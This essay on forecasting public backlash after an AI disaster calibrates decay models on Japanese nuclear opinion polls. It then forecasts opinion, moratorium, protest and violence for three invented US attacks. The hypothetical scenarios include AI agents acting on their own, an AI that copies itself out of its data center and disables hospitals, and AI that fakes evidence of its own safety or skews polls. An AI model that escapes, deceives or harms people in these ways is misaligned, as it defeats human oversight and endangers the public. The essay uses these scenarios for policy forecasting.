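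One of the longest published series comes from the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), a public relations body for nuclear power. JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査 調査結果のお知らせ* (2025) gives results from surveys of 1,200 people a year, who could say that Japan should abolish nuclear power immediately, abolish it gradually, keep it or expand it. Fitting the model to the share who chose immediate abolition takes four steps:

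1. Set B + P. JAERO didn't ask this question before the accident, so nobody can separate the baseline from the lasting shift. A total of 4% is a reasonable guess, since it is just below the lowest result, 4.4%.
2. Subtract it from two results. Immediate abolition had 16.2% support in November 2014 and 8.4% in October 2020, which leaves temporary shifts of 12.2 and 4.4 points.
3. Find the half-life. The temporary shift halved log₂(12.2/4.4) = 1.47 times in 5.9 years, so h = 5.9/1.47, or about 4 years.
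4. Project back to the accident. November 2014 was about 3.7 years after it, so T = 12.2 × 2^(3.7/4), or about 23 points.

The fitted model is S(t) = 4 + 23 × 2^(−t/4). The table compares it with all 11 results and also shows the share who wanted to abolish nuclear power immediately or gradually.

| Year | Abolish immediately | Model | Abolish immediately or gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16.2% | 16.2% | 64.0% |
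| 2015 | 14.8% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| 2016 | 16.9% | 12.7% | 62.1% |
| 2017 | 14.9% | 11.4% | 64.3% |
| 2018 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 60.5% |
| 2019 | 11.2% | 9.2% | 60.6% |
| 2020 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 56.4% |
| 2021 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 48.8% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 6.6% | 46.7% |
| 2024 | 4.9% | 6.2% | 44.7% |

The model matches 2014 and 2020 because it was fitted to those two results. It is about 4 points too low in 2016 and 2017, which is more than the survey's margin of error of about 2 points, and about 2 points too high in 2022 and 2023. Opposition barely fell at first and then fell quickly, whereas in the model it falls fastest at the start.

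The half-life also depends heavily on the forecaster's choices. If B + P is 0% instead of 4%, the same two results give a half-life of about 6 years. If B + P stays at 4% but the second result comes from 2022 instead of 2020, the half-life is 2 years. Because the first survey took place more than three and a half years after the accident, none of these fits could show a rebound in the first few months.

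In the last column of the table, the share who wanted to abolish nuclear power sooner or later stayed close to 60% until 2021, then fell by 11.5 points in a single year. That doesn't look like decay, and no half-life estimated before 2022 would have predicted the drop, because it followed a war and a rise in energy prices.

Many people who stopped opposing nuclear power didn't become supporters. From 2014 to 2024, the share who wanted to keep or expand it rose from 10.1% to 18.3%, while the share who answered "don't know" rose from 20.6% to 33.1%. When JAERO asked the undecided why, the most common answer was that they didn't know which information to believe. *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (Nagata, 2026) notes that "don't know" answers rose especially sharply among people aged 24 and under. Undecided people are the most likely to turn against a technology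 after another accident, so this kind of recovery may be fragile.

### Forecasting decay after an AI disaster

In the central estimate, the lethal grid attack initially raises the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives by 14 points, from 53% to 67%. The table applies three assumptions to that increase.

| Assumption | P | T | h | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
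|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebound, similar to Britain after Fukushima | 0 | 14 | 3 months | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Half of the shift lasts | 7 | 7 | 1 year | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| No rebound, similar to the Netherlands after Chernobyl | 14 | 0 | none | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point, though its values are guesses. A full rebound seems less likely than it was in Britain, because the attack would happen at home. A poll after three months could rule out a full rebound, but would barely distinguish the other two assumptions, which differ by only 1 point. Pollsters should therefore ask the same question after one, three, six and 12 months. Even with a baseline from before the attack, the model has three unknowns, so a smooth decline can always be made to fit, or nearly fit, three later polls. At least four are needed to begin testing it.

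If another disaster happened before the backlash had faded, the new reaction would add to what was left of the old one. Suppose each disaster adds a temporary shift of 7 points with a half-life of one year. After a year, 3.5 points would remain, so a second disaster then would raise the temporary shift to 10.5 points. If disasters happened every year, the temporary shift would eventually reach nearly 14 points after each one. Any lasting shifts would also add up. The real increases would probably be smaller, because each disaster would leave fewer people to persuade and some people would get used to the news.

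A scandal can have a similar effect without another accident, although the effect may stay local. News of data fraud at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka nuclear plant had come out by early February 2026, when Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) described it as renewing safety concerns. The *Asahi* poll that month found 35% opposed to restarts, the same share as two years earlier. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that the company withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at the plant in September, after an investigation by outside lawyers. After an AI disaster, evidence that a company had falsified its safety tests could end that company's plans without changing national opinion of AI.

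## A worked forecast for three kinds of AI disaster

This section applies all eleven steps to three invented attacks, each set in the United States in early 2027. Numbers marked J are judgments, and the rest come from evidence in earlier sections or from arithmetic.

- **Payments attack:** AI agents break into the networks that process card payments and halt them for four days. Businesses lose $40 billion. Nobody dies, and the developer admits that its agents acted on their own.
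- **Chlorine leak:** An AI agent that runs a chemical plant opens a set of valves, and the gas kills 100 people. The developer blames a hacker, the White House blames a foreign state, and part of the agent's log is missing.
- **Hospital attack:** An AI system copies itself out of its developer's data center and disables hospital and ambulance systems in several states. About 3,000 people die before engineers stop it six days later. Complete logs show that no person ordered the attack.

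### Support for stopping AI development

Opposition here means the share of Americans who would halt development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. A Quinnipiac University poll put that share at 30% in September 2026. Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. That same month, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported Senator Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

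The first shift in opinion is

(100 − baseline) × s × a

where s is the switching rate among people who blame AI for the attack and a is the share of the public who do. After the nuclear accidents, hardly anyone doubted that a reactor had failed, so a was close to 100% and the switching rates from those accidents can serve as s.

| Input | Payments attack | Chlorine leak | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
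| Baseline | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| s, low | 0% (Britain after Fukushima) | 17% (Three Mile Island) | 30% (J) |
| s, central | 8% (J) | 30% (J) | 47% (Britain after Chernobyl) |
| s, high | 17% (Three Mile Island) | 47% (Britain after Chernobyl) | 62% (Yugoslavia after Chernobyl) |
| a | 100% (J) | 60% (J) | 100% (J) |
| **First shift, central** | **6 points** | **13 points** | **33 points** |

Matching an accident to an attack is a matter of judgment. The 60% for the chlorine leak is loosely based on the two-thirds of Americans who came to believe COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory.

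The central estimate assumes that half of the shift lasts and the rest fades with a half-life of one year (J). The low estimate assumes that all of it fades at that rate, and the high estimate assumes that none of it does. The ranges are then widened on each side by 3 points after one year and 10 points after five years (J), because unrelated events also change opinion, as rising energy prices did in Japan in 2022.

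| Would stop development | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments attack | 35% (30–42%) | 34% (27–45%) | 33% (20–52%) |
| Chlorine leak | 42% (37–50%) | 39% (31–53%) | 36% (20–60%) |
| Hospital attack | 62% (50–73%) | 55% (38–76%) | 47% (21–83%) |

These ranges should contain the true figure about 80% of the time (J). After the payments attack, the expected rise is barely larger than the margin of error between two polls, so a pollster could easily miss it. After the hospital attack, a majority would probably want a pause of at least a year. The five-year range for that attack is so wide that it rules out very little, because the figure will also depend on what else happens by 2032.

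### Moratorium, protest, violence and a new party

| Outcome | Payments attack | Chlorine leak | Hospital attack | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal halt on new frontier models for at least 30 days, within a year | 3% (J) | 8% (J) | 25% (J) | The 2010 drilling moratorium; Merkel's reversal; the conditions for a blanket ban |
| A million protesters in one weekend, within a year | 2% (J) | 5% (J) | 30% (J) | The 10% guess for crowds in the millions after the grid attack |
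| An attempt to injure or kill someone who works for an AI company, within three months | 22% | 31% | 71% | One such attack in 2026, multiplied by 1, 1.5 and 5 (J) |
| A new anti-AI party wins a seat in Congress, within two years | under 1% (J) | 1% (J) | 5% (J) | The 2% guess for the grid attack; single-member districts |

The president is the main obstacle to a moratorium. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know and gave a similar reason. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The 25% chance of a moratorium after the hospital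 attack is the sum of a 20% chance that the president orders or accepts a halt and a 5% chance that Congress forces one on him.

The president may not be able to rely on the argument about China for long after thousands of deaths. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds already disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. He could reverse course to avoid losing votes, as Merkel did after Fukushima.

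The violence estimates use the formula from the section on hostility, with a base rate of one attack a year. This rate counts the firebombing of Sam Altman's home but not the shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's house, because the councilman didn't work for an AI company. Even without a disaster, the formula gives a 22% chance of at least one attack in any three months, so an attack soon after the payments outage would be weak evidence that the outage caused it.

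### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time for the chlorine leak. The opinion figures come from the formula, and the probabilities are all judgments.

| Assumption | Would stop development after one month | Moratorium | Mass protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 8% | 5% |
| Attribution: 30% blame AI | 36% | 3% | 2% |
| Attribution: everyone blames AI | 50% | 15% | 8% |
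| Dependence: half of adults rely on AI and switch half as often | 39% | 6% | 5% |
| Campaign: no active groups, s falls to 25% (J) | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Campaign: unions and churches join, s rises to 35% (J) | 44% | 11% | 20% |

Attribution changes opinion the most, by 14 points between its two settings, compared with 4 for the campaign and 3 for dependence. It also has the largest effect on the chance of a moratorium. The campaign matters most for protest, as it did after Chernobyl. Unless the forecast is about protest, a forecaster with limited time would therefore do best to study what people believe about the cause.

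The result partly reflects how far each assumption was varied, but the wide range for attribution seems fair because some attacks would be much harder to trace than a chlorine leak. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* asks whether people would attribute an AI-caused pandemic to AI at all. It adds that a severe pandemic could leave society too busy dealing with the harm to govern AI, while AI development continued at nearly the same pace. Millions of deaths might then produce less opposition to AI than the 3,000 in the hospital attack.

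Dependence may matter even less than the table suggests. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Daily use doesn't seem to make people much less worried about AI, although it could still make them reluctant to give it up.

### Reference-class forecasting

The estimates so far start from the details of each attack. In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster instead chooses a class of similar past events, counts how many led to the outcome, and then adjusts for important differences. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out.

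For the moratorium, the reference class could be six technological disasters: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Tempe crash, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima. In three of the six cases, the country where the disaster happened halted some part of the technology nationwide within about 14 months. American regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for reactors for most of a year after Three Mile Island, the United States imposed a drilling moratorium after Deepwater Horizon, and Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima. The rate is 50%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%.

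The 25% forecast for the hospital attack is half that rate, for three reasons. A reference class made up of famous disasters overstates the usual reaction. No federal agency can halt AI by withholding permits. None of the three governments thought a halt would give a rival a decisive advantage. Someone who finds these adjustments too strong could reasonably put the chance at 40%.

The choice of class can matter more than the count. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. An American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron, but Americans feared that the Soviet Union would next put nuclear warheads in orbit, and this fear led to a space race. If most people came to believe that a foreign state had caused the chlorine leak, Sputnik would be a better comparison than Three Mile Island, and the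 backlash could be a demand for faster American AI development.

### Whether any past disaster is a fair comparison

*Warning shots a theory* calls the usual comparisons a bad "reference class" because AI threatens politicians' own lives. This gives some reason to distrust a count of past government decisions. It is a weaker objection to the opinion figures, which rest on how ordinary people react to frightening news, and there is no obvious reason why those reactions would change with the technology.

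A more serious difference is that a copy of the AI system could still be running after the attack, on computers that nobody has found, whereas a melted reactor stays where it is. The decay model would then fail, because it assumes a single event after which the danger recedes. People might stay afraid for as long as the search lasted. They might also put off any argument about a moratorium and support the government and the AI companies, if those companies had the best tools for finding the copy.

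A surviving system could also influence what people read about the attack. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, a superhuman AI produces false evidence that it is safe, and people who suspect it sound like conspiracy theorists. Earlier in the scenario, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash. Manipulation could therefore push opinion in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for.

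An AI system could also distort polls by filling in thousands of opt-in online surveys, so after an attack like this a forecaster should trust only samples that pollsters recruit by mail or telephone. Even those samples would reflect opinions that the system had helped to form.

Past disasters are still useful, but a forecaster should set aside some probability for a world in which they don't apply. Suppose that after the hospital attack there is a 10% chance that a copy is still active and shaping the news (J), and that in this case any level of support for stopping between 10% and 90% is equally likely. The average forecast falls only from 62% to about 61% (0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 50), but support below 50% or above 73% becomes more likely than the table implies.

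### Published predictions

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed published account of a public backlash against AI. In its scenario, 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the leading AI company and 60% disapprove. In October, a whistleblower reveals that the company's secret AI seems to be working against it. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By March 2028, most of the public wants AI to stop, but the government never bans it.

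The lack of a ban fits the 3% for the payments attack, since nobody dies in the leak either. The 20% seems high for an event without casualties, although the scenario also includes job losses and far more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, was more cautious about an earlier stage of it. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* defends the project's forecast that only 4% would name AI in 2027 in response to AI systems that can hack autonomously. It points out that answers to Gallup's question are hard to shift even for problems that worry many people, and that only 1% had just named climate change. For the payments attack, something between 4% and 10% seems more likely than 20% (J).

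The prediction about protest looks too high so far. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that organizers claimed up to 500 people attended a march past the offices of three AI companies in early 2026, and PauseAI's November rally drew about 1,000.

In the scenario's other ending, public pressure helps persuade a committee of officials and executives to slow down the leading project, in a six-to-four vote. Congress passes no halt, and the decision doesn't bind rival companies. The moratorium estimate would miss this effect because it covers only national moratoriums.

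Most open forecasting questions are about whether a disaster will happen, not how people would react to one. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects several, including one with a 44% forecast that an AI disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage before 2070. An exception is Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which asked whether the policy response would be insufficient. The 22 forecasters put the chance at 69%. That is compatible with a 25% chance of a moratorium after 3,000 deaths, but it's only weak support for that estimate, because the group was small and a response could be sufficient without a moratorium or insufficient with one.

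*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a forum post, gives a rough guess of 33% for the chance that a flashpoint within two years brings millions of people worldwide into protests against AI. That is higher than the 30% for the hospital attack, even though the post doesn't assume any disaster. But the post's forecast is easier to meet, because it counts protests worldwide over two years and doesn't require everyone to march on the same weekend. It also gives job losses or government surveillance as the likely trigger. If that is right, a lethal attack might bring out large crowds mainly where people were already angry about work.

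### Judging someone else's forecast

Most published claims about a coming backlash fail at least one of these checks, usually the first or the second.

1. Does it name the exact poll question, and a baseline from before the attack?
2. Does it give separate estimates, with deadlines, for opinion, bans, protest, violence and votes?
3. Is it conditional on a disaster, and does it describe the disaster's cause as well as its death toll?
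4. Did the forecaster choose the past cases before looking at how people reacted to them?
5. Does it estimate how many people will blame AI, and whether the parties will differ?
6. Does it say which numbers are guesses?
7. Does the range widen with time, and does it allow for a second attack?
8. Could someone tell a year later whether it was wrong?

### Signs to watch in the first month

The size of each change below is a judgment.

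| Sign | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties name the same cause in the first week | Move the share who blame AI toward 90% if they name the AI system, or toward 30% if they name a foreign state |
| The developer gives investigators complete logs | Narrow the range for attribution |
| A chief executive or official had recently called the system safe | Raise the switching rate by about a quarter |
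| Most people say other companies' systems could do the same | Expect demands for a halt more than for a recall |
| The president suspends similar systems within days | Halve the estimate of protest, and raise the chance of a moratorium |
| Large unions or churches call for the same march within two weeks | Double or triple the chance of mass protest |
| Officials repeat the companies' argument that smarter AI would have prevented the attack, a reply that *Will there be warning shots?* predicts | Halve the chance of a moratorium |
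| A system from a different company causes another incident | Start again from the latest poll, with a higher switching rate |
| Investigators can't confirm that every copy of the system is offline | Stop using the decay model until they can |
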